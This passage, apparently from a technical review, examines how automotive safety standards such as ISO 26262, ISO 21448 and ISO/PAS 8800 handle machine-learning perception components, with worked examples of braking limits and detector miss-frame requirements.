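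Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO 26262 should state the purpose of its techniques and leave the details open. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes prevents confusion that could hide a bug. The standard could instead require accepted ways of making an implementation clearer, and developers could then look for ways that suit neural networks.

They also advise against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units to specify and test. Even if engineers identified parts of the network with distinct functions, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them.

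Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate before development starts that permits machine learning only for safety requirements that programmers cannot implement acceptably without it. The requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning, but radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and ordinary signal processing can meet the requirement "Detect obstacles within 10 metres". Since all pedestrians are obstacles, the second requirement may be enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things.

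An emergency brake designed on this advice would stop for every obstacle, including a drinks can, so its designers would have replaced an underspecified model with an oversimplified one. They could analyse the new model in advance, which is an improvement, but they would still have to show that unnecessary braking is rare enough.

For requirements that need learning, both analyses recommend partial specifications, data requirements, and architectures that tolerate errors. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone will ever reduce the error rate enough for a high ASIL.

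### What practitioners thought

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed 64 papers on verifying and validating safety-critical machine learning, held six workshops with Swedish automotive companies and surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of them in the car industry. The workshop participants could not say how to fit a deep network into ISO 26262. They did not know whether it was a single software unit or a larger component, what complete test coverage would mean for it, or which measure of accuracy its requirements should use.

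None of the solutions in the reviewed papers addressed how to specify requirements, which is where ISO 26262 verification fails. Most of the solutions were formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods. The practitioners surveyed preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of the 49 called extremely promising, and ranked probabilistic methods last. Only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for machine learning in safety-critical systems. The survey dates from the summer of 2017, when few respondents could have had much experience of such systems on the road.

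### Two routes to validation

If verification cannot show that the safety goal is met, validation has to. Spanfelner and colleagues propose two ways to do this and illustrate them with an algorithm that sorts vehicles in a video into "cars" and "others" by size and movement.

Engineers can validate the deductive model by analysing whether size and movement are always enough to tell a car from another vehicle, or how often they are not. They then verify that the program implements the rule correctly, and the ordinary methods of ISO 26262 are adequate for this step. Alternatively, they can validate the finished algorithm by running it on real or synthetic data and counting its mistakes. In the extreme case, they test the complete driving system as a black box on a very large set of real data and calculate a total failure rate. Separate verification of the code may then be unnecessary if the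 tests are statistically significant.

Spanfelner and colleagues say that both routes, analysis and testing, lead to the same result. That is true for a rule that engineers can write down, but a trained network has no readable rule to analyse. Its developers have to rely largely on testing, so verification depends on the quantity and choice of test data.

On either route, the test has to use the actual output of the upstream parts, including their measurement errors and wrong assumptions. In a hypothetical example, a program calls anything wider than 1.3 metres a car, all cars are 1.8 metres wide and all motorcycles are 0.8 metres wide. With perfect measurements, the program classifies every car and motorcycle correctly. If the upstream software measures width with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.25 metres, the program misclassifies 2.3% of each, although neither the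 rule nor the code has changed.

The Uber crash in Tempe shows how idealised test inputs can mislead. The prediction software might well have passed a test that gave it a steady label of "pedestrian", but on the road the label kept changing.

Validation also takes a lot of work to maintain. When developers retrain a detector, the inputs to everything downstream change, and the old test results may no longer hold. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on the same data can produce a different network, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse.

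### Four responses

Spanfelner and colleagues consider four ways a manufacturer could respond to insufficient models. They judge the first, ignoring the insufficiency, to be the worst because the risks can be as serious as those from broken hardware.

A manufacturer could also devise its own solution. This may be the only option for an entirely new technology, but Spanfelner and colleagues think it is dangerous in the long run. A private method is little help in a liability case and provides no common basis for comparing products. It also complicates business between carmakers and suppliers, who need shared definitions of quality.

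IEC 61496-4-2, a standard for cameras that protect people from factory machinery, has been considered for cars, but its approach was judged not to transfer directly. This is probably because a camera guarding a machine can have a fixed view and controlled lighting.

They favour combining these ideas within ISO 26262. Everything that engineers can specify would stay under the existing rules, and an insufficient model would be acceptable if the manufacturer showed that its safety measures work and that the residual risk is small enough. As precedent, they point out that ISO 26262 already handles random hardware failures with probabilities, and that its parent standard, IEC 61508, applies residual risk far more widely, including the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. An annex to Part 3 of ISO 26262 also mentions a failure rate for the whole system that includes systematic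 faults, but gives no guidance on handling it.

For a camera system in which a false detection could violate the safety goal, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Identify the factors that impair recognition with this particular sensor.
2. Build a test suite that combines these factors, leaving out combinations that are rare enough to neglect.
3. Measure the rate of false detections on the suite.
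4. Model the rest of the processing statistically and estimate how often the whole system would violate the safety goal, with a level of confidence.
5. Compare the estimate with an accepted rate, and keep monitoring violations after release.

The manufacturer would set the accepted rate at first, and ideally a consortium of carmakers and suppliers would later agree on one. Outside assessors would examine the testing process, because Spanfelner and colleagues thought that evaluating algorithms in general was neither possible nor reasonable. They also thought it was too early for one standard test suite, because sensors differed and much of the technology was proprietary. Two of the six authors worked for TÜV SÜD, which sells such assessments, but that doesn't affect the argument for them.

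Leaving rare combinations of factors out of testing is risky because together they can make up a substantial share of driving. Suppose there are 20 independent factors, each present 5% of the time. Any particular set of three, with the other 17 absent, occurs in only about 0.005% of driving, but three or more factors coincide in 7.5% of driving. Spanfelner and colleagues require a rigorous argument that whatever the tests leave out is small in total. That argument would have to cover factors nobody has thought of, and they admit that a strict proof is impossible.

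Participants in the Swedish workshops asked whether they could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical targets. This comparison also has limits, because random hardware failures affect one car at a time, while a misclassification can recur in every car that meets the same conditions. A failure rate can still describe misclassifications if the test data contain those conditions about as often as real traffic does.

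### Extending ISO 26262 or writing another standard

Spanfelner and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 itself should cover insufficient models, mainly because almost every function has insufficiencies. If the standard excluded them for driver assistance, it would also have to exclude them for airbags and electronic stability control to be consistent, and would become "largely useless and inapplicable".

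The conclusion goes too far. An airbag can misfire because of a cracked solder joint, a programming error or a pothole that resembles a crash. If another standard covered the pothole, ISO 26262 could still cover the other two. Stability control is also an odd example, since the same paper says that it relies on physical models complete enough to show that the design is safe. Still, the argument shows that the boundary between the standards cannot depend on whether a product is old or new, because if insufficiencies belong in another standard, that includes the airbag's.

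Borg and colleagues argue for new standards because they do not believe quick fixes can adapt ISO 26262, which was written long before deep networks in cars were an issue. The best support for their view is that Part 6 is based on rigorous development instead of a measured error rate. A learned component needs that measurement because rigorous development alone does not establish how often it errs.

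Salay and colleagues identify another gap in the standard's scope. Drivers may overestimate the automation, grow complacent and stop watching the road, which can cause a crash without any malfunction. Salay and colleagues would broaden the standard's definition of a hazard to include such cases.

Radlak and colleagues, most of them at the functional safety company exida, argue for staying with ISO 26262 rather than writing a separate standard for machine learning, which would take years to negotiate and might duplicate or contradict existing ones. Learned components also share hardware and exchange data with ordinary software, so engineers have to integrate and test the two together anyway. ISO 26262 already names methods such as fault injection without defining them in detail, so engineers can use equivalents suited to machine learning. Radlak and colleagues assign each new activity, from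 specifying data to monitoring after release, to a document that the standard already requires.

This gives engineers a place to record their evidence, but no way to judge how much is enough. Radlak and colleagues leave pass and fail criteria out of their proposal, so a manufacturer could complete every document and still not know whether its pedestrian detector was safe to sell. The same question would arise with a separate standard. ISO nevertheless chose separate documents for insufficiencies and for machine learning, and kept ISO 26262 for faults.

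## What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO began work on a standard for functional insufficiencies in 2016, issued a preliminary version in 2019 and published ISO 21448 in June 2022 (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. The two documents give engineers a vocabulary and a process for dealing with failures that occur without a fault, but neither sets a limit on how often a car may fail.

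### From an insufficiency to an injury

In ISO 21448, the chain of causes leading to harm begins with a functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, such as a rule that treats a pattern of radar echoes as a vehicle, or a performance insufficiency, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition in the traffic scenario activates it. The table shows this chain for both errors of an emergency brake. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses an example much like the one in the right-hand column.

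| Link in the chain | Braking for nothing | Failing to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The radar does not measure height | The detector misses too many obstacles |
| Triggering condition | A drinks can on the road | A stopped vehicle of unusual appearance in heavy rain |
| Hazardous behaviour | Hard braking on an open road | No braking |
| Hazard | A vehicle behind could hit the car | The car could hit an obstacle |
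| Condition that allows harm | Another vehicle is close behind | The stopped vehicle blocks the lane |
| Hazardous event | Hard braking with a vehicle close behind | No braking on the approach to the stopped vehicle |
| Last chance to avoid harm | The driver behind brakes or swerves | The car's own driver brakes, or the vehicle ahead moves off |
| Harm | Injuries in the rear-end collision | Injuries in the collision |

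The conditions that trigger an error may differ from those that make it dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that an obstacle's colour can affect a camera image but does not affect whether missing the obstacle leads to harm. Road friction affects the harm but not the image. A stopped vehicle matters in both ways because the detector misses it and the car hits it. Separating the two kinds of condition lets analysts judge how dangerous a lack of braking would be before they know what might cause it.

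No model of traffic is complete, so ISO 21448 requires engineers to search for the situations in which the gaps matter. How they classify a gap is partly a choice. In the drinks can example, one engineer might call the gap a performance insufficiency of the radar and fit a better sensor, while another might call it an insufficiency of specification and change the rule for what counts as a vehicle.

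The chain leaves out timing, which matters a great deal for learned components. A detector that loses a stopped vehicle for a single video frame does little harm, because the car can brake slightly harder afterwards. A car braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² stops in 24 metres. If it starts braking 0.1 seconds late, it needs 4.2 m/s² to stop at the same point. A delay of 0.5 seconds raises this to 5.6 m/s², and a delay of 1.2 seconds to about 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

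Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore want engineers to specify hazardous patterns of errors, such as the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle during the approach. They would derive these patterns by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to each component. They note that ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but offers no concrete method.

### Four groups of scenarios

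ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A stopped car in daylight, which the brake handles well | A drinks can that engineers know will trigger the brake |
| **Unknown** | An odd trailer that nobody thought of but the radar detects anyway | An object that nobody thought of and the radar misreads |

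Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the residual risk is acceptable. They search for unknown ones, then change the design or restrict the ODD so that the scenarios they find are no longer hazardous. The two groups need different evidence because engineers can test known scenarios directly but can only estimate how many unknown ones remain.

Knowing about a scenario doesn't make it safe. Uber knew that people in Tempe crossed the road between junctions, but its software did not allow for this. A scenario can also change groups, because the groups describe one car with one version of its software. Articulated buses were presumably a harmless scenario for Cruise until its faulty software release of January 2023, after which they were a hazardous scenario that nobody at the company knew about.

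### A loop from Clause 5 to Clause 13

The process in ISO 21448 runs through nine clauses, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima summarise. The table sets out what each activity needs and produces.

| Clause | Activity | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | The planned function | The ODD, use cases, driving policy and system design |
| 6 | Evaluating hazards | The specification | Hazards, and acceptance criteria for their risk |
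| 7 | Finding insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The hazards and the system design | A list of causes, and an estimate of the risk from them |
| 8 | Modifying the system | Any risk that fails the criteria | A changed design or a narrower ODD, which goes back to Clause 5 |
| 9 | Planning verification and validation | The acceptance criteria and the known causes | Validation targets and a test strategy |
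| 10 | Testing known scenarios | The strategy and the known hazardous scenarios | Evidence of how the system handles them |
| 11 | Exploring unknown scenarios | The strategy | Newly found hazardous scenarios, and evidence about those that remain |
| 12 | Judging the residual risk | All the evidence so far | A decision on release |
| 13 | Watching the system in operation | Data from cars on the road | New insufficiencies, which re-enter the process |

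For the radar brake, the team would identify unintended braking as a hazard in Clause 6 and set a limit on the harm it may cause. In Clause 7 they would list drinks cans, gully covers and similar objects as triggering conditions, and estimate how often these would lead to a rear-end collision. If the estimate exceeded the limit, they might add a camera under Clause 8 and start again. Otherwise they would go on to testing, and return to Clause 8 if the system failed to meet the criteria.

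ISO 21448 offers several principles for setting the limit. Under GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces. A positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh the new risks. ALARP means reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the added risk to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

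Putze and colleagues quote a second condition from Clause 7, that no known scenario may lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. An automatic braking system that prevented many crashes but regularly failed to detect people in wheelchairs might pass the average test and still fail this condition.

The process resembles the one Spanfelner and colleagues proposed in 2012, except that they wanted the industry to agree on an accepted rate. ISO 21448 leaves that choice to each manufacturer.

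### Circular definitions

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center examined how a developer could use measurements to show that a car satisfies ISO 21448. They found that the standard's central definitions are circular. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, but does not define hazardous behaviour. Its diagrams show such behaviour occurring when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, but the definitions of those two terms refer back to hazardous behaviour. Strictly speaking, this leaves SOTIF itself without a clear definition.

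They fix the circular definitions by starting from harm, defined as injury to people. A hazard is then any potential source of harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the remaining definitions follow from these. Most engineers would probably read the terms this way without being told to.

Other ambiguities are more troublesome because they affect what people measure. A "hazardous event" could mean a point in time or a longer situation, so two teams could count different numbers of events in the same recording. The standard's examples also treat collisions as hazards. If the collision is the hazard, people can control it only through things like seat belts and airbags, whereas emergency braking is still available if the hazard is an unsafe distance to the vehicle ahead.

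Putze and colleagues illustrate their preferred reading with a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. A car that cannot detect the ice keeps its usual distance, which is already hazardous behaviour. The hazardous event occurs when the ice starts to fall. They would also extend controllability, which in ISO 26262 covers only people's reactions, to include those of the driving system. Without that change, a driverless car's ability to avoid the ice would not count towards controllability.

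Another problem is that ISO 21448 equates "intended functionality" with specified functionality. Putze and colleagues point out that what society demands, what engineers intend and what they specify can all differ.

### Severity and controllability as yes or no

ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL. Analysts estimate severity and controllability much as they would under ISO 26262, but then check only whether each class is above 0. If both are, the analysts must set an acceptance criterion and look for causes. Exposure does not affect this decision.

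Putze and colleagues see this as a possible step backwards from ISO 26262 and criticise the lack of any general reasoning for it. They also argue that no identified hazard could strictly have a severity of "no harm", because a hazard can by definition lead to harm. They suggest "no harm in general" instead, to match the wording for controllability.

The simplification is useful as a first filter because analysts cannot dismiss a hazard by arguing that the situation is rare. But it does not rank the hazards that remain. It gives the same result for phantom braking that causes bruises and phantom braking that kills, so the difference in effort has to come from the acceptance criteria.

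Those criteria may be loose. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a binding requirement, and Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 confines these requirements to the objectives of each clause, which are abstract. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require anyone to quantify risk. The standard promotes quantitative criteria as examples, and the non-binding Annex C works through the arithmetic of one. In civil aviation, by comparison, the target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion hours.

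One manufacturer could therefore comply by measuring the rate of phantom braking and stating the uncertainty, while another could comply with a well-documented expert judgement. This freedom is useful for a driver assistance function with little data, but it means that compliance alone is weak evidence of how safe a driverless car is.

### The airbag falls between two standards

ISO 21448 is meant for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, derived from complex sensors and processing. The draft second edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, excludes from its scope existing systems with "well-established and well-trusted" design and validation methods, such as stability control and airbags.

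Spanfelner and colleagues warned in 2012 that if ISO 26262 excluded insufficiencies, it would also exclude those of airbags. That has happened. ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance and ISO 21448 is not intended for airbags, so neither standard covers an airbag that fires without any fault when the car drives over a pothole.

ISO's reason is that the industry already knows how to validate airbags, which is plausible after decades of use. But airbags were not new when BMW's misfired in 2003, and the German court did not accept industry custom as a sufficient excuse. A court could reject the same defence from another manufacturer that relied on custom alone.

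New technology could bring some airbags back into scope. ISO 21448 would presumably apply to an airbag that used cameras to fire before an impact, because it would depend on awareness of the surroundings. An airbag that used a trained network to classify jolts would fall under ISO/PAS 8800, which is not limited to functions that depend on such awareness.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, sooner than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI, mainly machine learning, in production vehicles other than mopeds. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers but ISO 21448 does not. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism for another function.

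It deals with three sources of unsafe behaviour, which a pedestrian detector can illustrate:

- An output insufficiency, such as a network that misses people in wheelchairs because its training data contain too few of them.
- A systematic error, such as a programming mistake in the code that resizes camera images.
- A random hardware error, such as a memory fault that changes one of the network's weights.

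ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 for systematic and hardware errors, and extends ISO 21448 for output insufficiencies. Hazard analysis is still done under those two standards, so a team applying ISO/PAS 8800 starts with safety requirements already assigned to the AI system. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI components, a description that fits small networks with discrete inputs, which engineers can verify exhaustively.

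One annex compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. Another covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, which had puzzled participants in the Swedish workshops.

### The AI safety lifecycle

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as iterative and based on the V-model. The team starts building its assurance argument at the beginning, alongside the safety requirements for the AI system. The argument then determines what evidence the later steps must supply.

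Data have their own lifecycle within the larger one. The team analyses how gaps in a dataset could affect safety, sets requirements for the data, designs and collects the dataset, and then verifies, validates and maintains it. Each safety requirement must link to the data requirements that support it, and they must link back to it. If the detector has to recognise wheelchair users at night, the team should be able to identify the images that serve this requirement and explain why they are in the dataset.

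The next steps are to verify the trained system and validate it within the larger system. A separate safety analysis is done to find the causes of errors, including errors seen in testing. After release, the manufacturer collects field data and evaluates new risks. It must approve any modified AI system again before putting it back on the road.

The two documents address several of the shortcomings that analysts had found in ISO 26262. They give a learned component its own requirements and a controlled dataset, and describe how to look for its weaknesses. But the gap between the tested data and all other inputs remains. ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would secure an acceptably low residual risk, because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly.

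ISO/PAS 8800 instead offers principles for building a project-specific argument. ISO's reason is fair, since an error rate that is harmless in a lane-keeping aid could be fatal in a driverless taxi. But this approach leaves the manufacturer to decide how much evidence is enough, and an assessor to judge that decision without a common criterion.

### A component below any ASIL

Abbaspour and colleagues, four engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, show how applying the three documents to one component can lead to different conclusions. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is in the ODD and permits activation only if it is. The component wrongly permits activation on a similar road next to a motorway, which the system cannot handle. The driver accepts the car's offer of hands-off driving,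 and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not considered |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM, below any ASIL | Residual risk assessment required |

Under ISO 26262 the class numbers add up to 6, one short of ASIL A, so ordinary quality management is enough. If the analysts had judged such roads to be common enough for the next exposure class, the component would have reached ASIL A. Their analysis also describes the hazard as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Abbaspour and colleagues reply that a driver may not know what the ODD requires.

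Both analyses found the hazard, so a team that used ISO 26262 alone would have found it too, but would not have been obliged to do more about it. ISO/PAS 8800 would not have helped either, because it applies where safety requirements have been assigned to the AI, and a QM rating produces none. The requirement in this case comes from ISO 21448 and calls for several kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD.

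The Qualcomm engineers derive numerical requirements for the AI from that requirement. For example, at least 99% of the component's judgements must be correct in normal conditions by day and night, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. The component must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a judgement, the component makes 180,000 judgements in ten hours at that minimum rate, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors instead of one. Only the stricter limit, one false judgement in ten hours, can therefore do much for safety.

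Even at that limit, the rest of the system has to keep most false judgements from causing undesired events. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false judgement in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so no more than one false judgement in a thousand may lead to an undesired event. The case study does not show that the system achieves this. Abbaspour and colleagues present their numbers as a proof of concept, and they assume that the original risk was too high without measuring it. The study is good evidence of how the standards classify a component, but it does not show how often such components fail.

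### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

Two other documents cover the whole automated vehicle. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision and gives a long list of topics the case should address. It helps most in preventing oversights, because a team has to explain why it left a topic out. Putze and colleagues count it among the standards with more extensive requirements than ISO 21448.

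ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), replaced a technical report from 2020. It connects design, verification, validation and operation in a layered safety case, and sets requirements for defining risk acceptance criteria. It also covers matters outside the driving system, such as user training and instructions for emergency services. One annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Others contain worked solutions, including a numerical acceptance criterion and a way to validate a system by computing collision rates. The main text is 38 pages long, and the annexes add another 113 but are informative, so following them is optional.

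### Where the law relies on these standards

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Putze and colleagues quote its requirement that auditors who assess such systems be competent in ISO 21448. This requirement limits who may judge a manufacturer's evidence, but does not directly require the manufacturer to comply with the standard.

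Germany went further with its ordinance on autonomous vehicles in defined operating areas, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). It requires a safety assessment that meets the state of the art. Putze and colleagues read the 2022 text, which lawmakers have since amended, to mean that compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient for this. Their reading gives great legal weight to a standard with few firm requirements.

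In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved broader rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. Theregulation will be considered adopted six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it is not yet in force as of early December 2026. Its companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States.

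Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the new rules rely less on pass or fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A manufacturer could use its work under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as part of the safety case.

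Officials are already working on a second phase. Documents listed for October 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, show several open problems. The United Kingdom found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provisions for assessing them. Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions or to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's processes for data, development and monitoring, in line with standards that include ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

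### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all three of its main standards for this problem. The third edition of ISO 26262 is still in working drafts. By June 2026, ISO had closed comments on a second working draft of Part 7, which covers production and operation. The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage, and study of its working draft began only on 3 July 2026. Working drafts must still go through committee and a vote by the national standards bodies. The first edition of ISO 21448 took six years from start to publication.

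ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. It had registered two preliminary projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2, to replace the document, but lists both as abandoned. Manufacturers still have to work with ISO 26262:2018, ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024.

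## Setting requirements for a learned component and its data

ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, so a team has to write them first. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague to test, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) still describes the step from such goals to pixel-level behaviour as "a major open issue". Engineers can specify the detector's output instead: which objects it must report, at what distance, for how many video frames it may miss them and how accurately it must place them. They can calculate some of these figures from physics. For the rest, the team has to choose data that partly substitute for the missing specification.

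### From a safety goal to a detector

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automated braking system in terms of a safety requirement for the vehicle, assumptions about its surroundings, and the components that must meet the requirement under those assumptions. A requirement on the detector is strict enough if the car avoids pedestrians whenever the detector meets that requirement, the braking controller works as specified, and the assumptions hold. If the designers assumed a dry road and the road is icy, even a perfect detector may not prevent a collision.

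The distance at which the detector must recognise pedestrians depends on the car's speed and how much warning the designers want. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, so four seconds' warning requires recognition at about 80 metres. How accurately the detector must locate pedestrians depends on the width of the car's path, since a sideways error of half a metre can make a person on the kerb appear to be in the path, or the reverse.

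The number of consecutive missed frames that is dangerous depends on the rest of the software. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. A tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, retains the stopped car through short gaps but drops it after nine consecutive misses. A single miss is therefore harmless, but 14 in a row at the wrong moment lead to a crash.

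*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) found that several aviation guidelines give no examples of turning a system's safety objectives into performance requirements for its parts, and do not apply to parts that contain machine learning. So these guidelines don't give engineers a ready-made method for deriving such requirements.

### What an average hides

Developers usually score detectors by recall, the share of real objects detected, and precision, the share of detections that are real. The F1 score combines the two. These measures count every object in every frame equally.

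Two detectors with the same recall can cause different numbers of crashes. Suppose each processes 100 approaches to a stopped car, at 50 frames per approach, and misses 70 of the 5,000 frames, for a recall of 98.6%. One misses a single frame in each of 70 approaches and causes no crashes. The other misses 14 frames in a row in each of five approaches, just when the automated car needs to brake, and causes five crashes.

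The average can also hide which object the detector missed. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car approaching a junction. The car's detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course but finds most of the other objects, so the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93. A safety score that takes distance into account falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The two kinds of score agree in most scenarios, so a good F1 score is still worth having, but it can't serve as the requirement.

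A requirement may also hold only in some conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines this for a lidar detector that discards a detection when its estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between keeping wrong detections and discarding correct ones, and each correct detection discarded is a car missing from the planning software's input. The usual measure of an uncertainty estimate, AUROC, runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation of right and wrong detections. A designer cannot tell from AUROC whether any particular threshold keeps both errors within their limits in both rain and sunshine.

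### Working backwards from the crash

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) adds duration and size to the errors in the ISO 21448 chain. Their method for finding dangerous error patterns, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), starts from deviations by the car that can lead to a crash and traces them back through the software to the detector.

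In their example, a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop five metres behind a stationary vehicle. Its brakes can deliver 8 m/s². The analysts interrupt the braking, and during each interruption the car accelerates at 1 m/s² until it reaches its original speed. The table shows the worst possible outcome for each total interruption time.

| Total interruption | Highest impact speed | Worst severity class |
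|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The limit of 1.97 seconds comes from simple mechanics. Suppose the interruption starts when the car has slowed to *v* and lasts for a time *τ*. At the start, *v*²/2 + 5 metres remain. The car covers *vτ* + *τ*²/2 metres while speeding up to *v* + *τ*, and then needs (*v* + *τ*)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. It just touches the other vehicle if

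*v*²/2 + 5 = *vτ* + *τ*²/2 + (*v* + *τ*)²/16.

The smallest *τ* that solves this is 1.97 seconds, for a car that has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is eight metres away. An interruption at the beginning of the stop, at 15 m/s, would have to last 6.9 seconds to cause a collision. The end of a gentle stop is therefore the most sensitive part, which few people would guess, so a requirement based on intuition could easily allow too long an interruption there.

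The next step is to work back from the brakes to the detector. In the model, the car stops braking exactly when the tracker loses the vehicle. The tracker fills short gaps in detection and never adds new ones, so any limit on missed frames that is safe for the tracker is also safe for the detector. At ten frames a second, missing fewer than 19 out of 150 frames cannot cause a collision. The analysis ends at the neural network because nobody can work out which images would make it miss a vehicle, so the team has to measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs.

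Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a real driving system in a detailed simulator. After adjusting the model to that car, they calculated that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. They then ran 100 simulations for each of several longer gaps. With 23 misses there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it always crashed. The calculated limit was lower than the simulated one mainly because the model used a higher acceleration during the gap than the car reached.

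They conclude that the detector requirement should limit how often 24 or more misses occur within 56 frames, the length of this approach. That removes the model's safety margin. Although 100 runs with 23 misses produced no crashes, the true crash rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. A more cautious requirement would set the limit at 17 misses.

An acceptance criterion for the vehicle then limits how often the detector may produce a dangerous pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the criterion permits one such crash in 10 million kilometres and that the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 10 kilometres. If every dangerous pattern leads to a crash, the pattern may occur in at most one approach in a million.

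The average miss rate is a poor guide to whether a detector meets this requirement. If a detector missed 5% of frames independently of one another, it would miss 24 or more of 56 frames in about one approach in 20 quadrillion. If it instead detected 19 out of 20 stopped vehicles in every frame and never detected the twentieth, its average miss rate would still be 5%, but it would miss that many frames in one approach in 20. Real detectors fall between these two cases, probably closer to the second than one would like, because successive frames show the same vehicle in the same weather.

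ISO 21448 also calls for engineers to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that for neural networks this may be neither feasible nor necessary, and that it is enough to measure the rate of dangerous patterns in each group of conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly accepts inevitable deviations by the perception software as long as defined variables capture their size, and assesses them through a statistical test of the whole system. Measuring failures without identifying their triggers works only if the test data contain the relevant conditions. Knowing the triggers helps a team collect those data. For example, a team that knows its detector fails on overturned trucks can collect pictures of them.

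### Facts that every correct output must satisfy

Even without a full specification, engineers know some facts about the correct outputs. Salay and Czarnecki call these facts partial specifications, which are constraints that every input-output pair must satisfy. Unlike a training set, which covers a finite number of images, a constraint can cover infinitely many.

| Constraint | Example for pedestrians |
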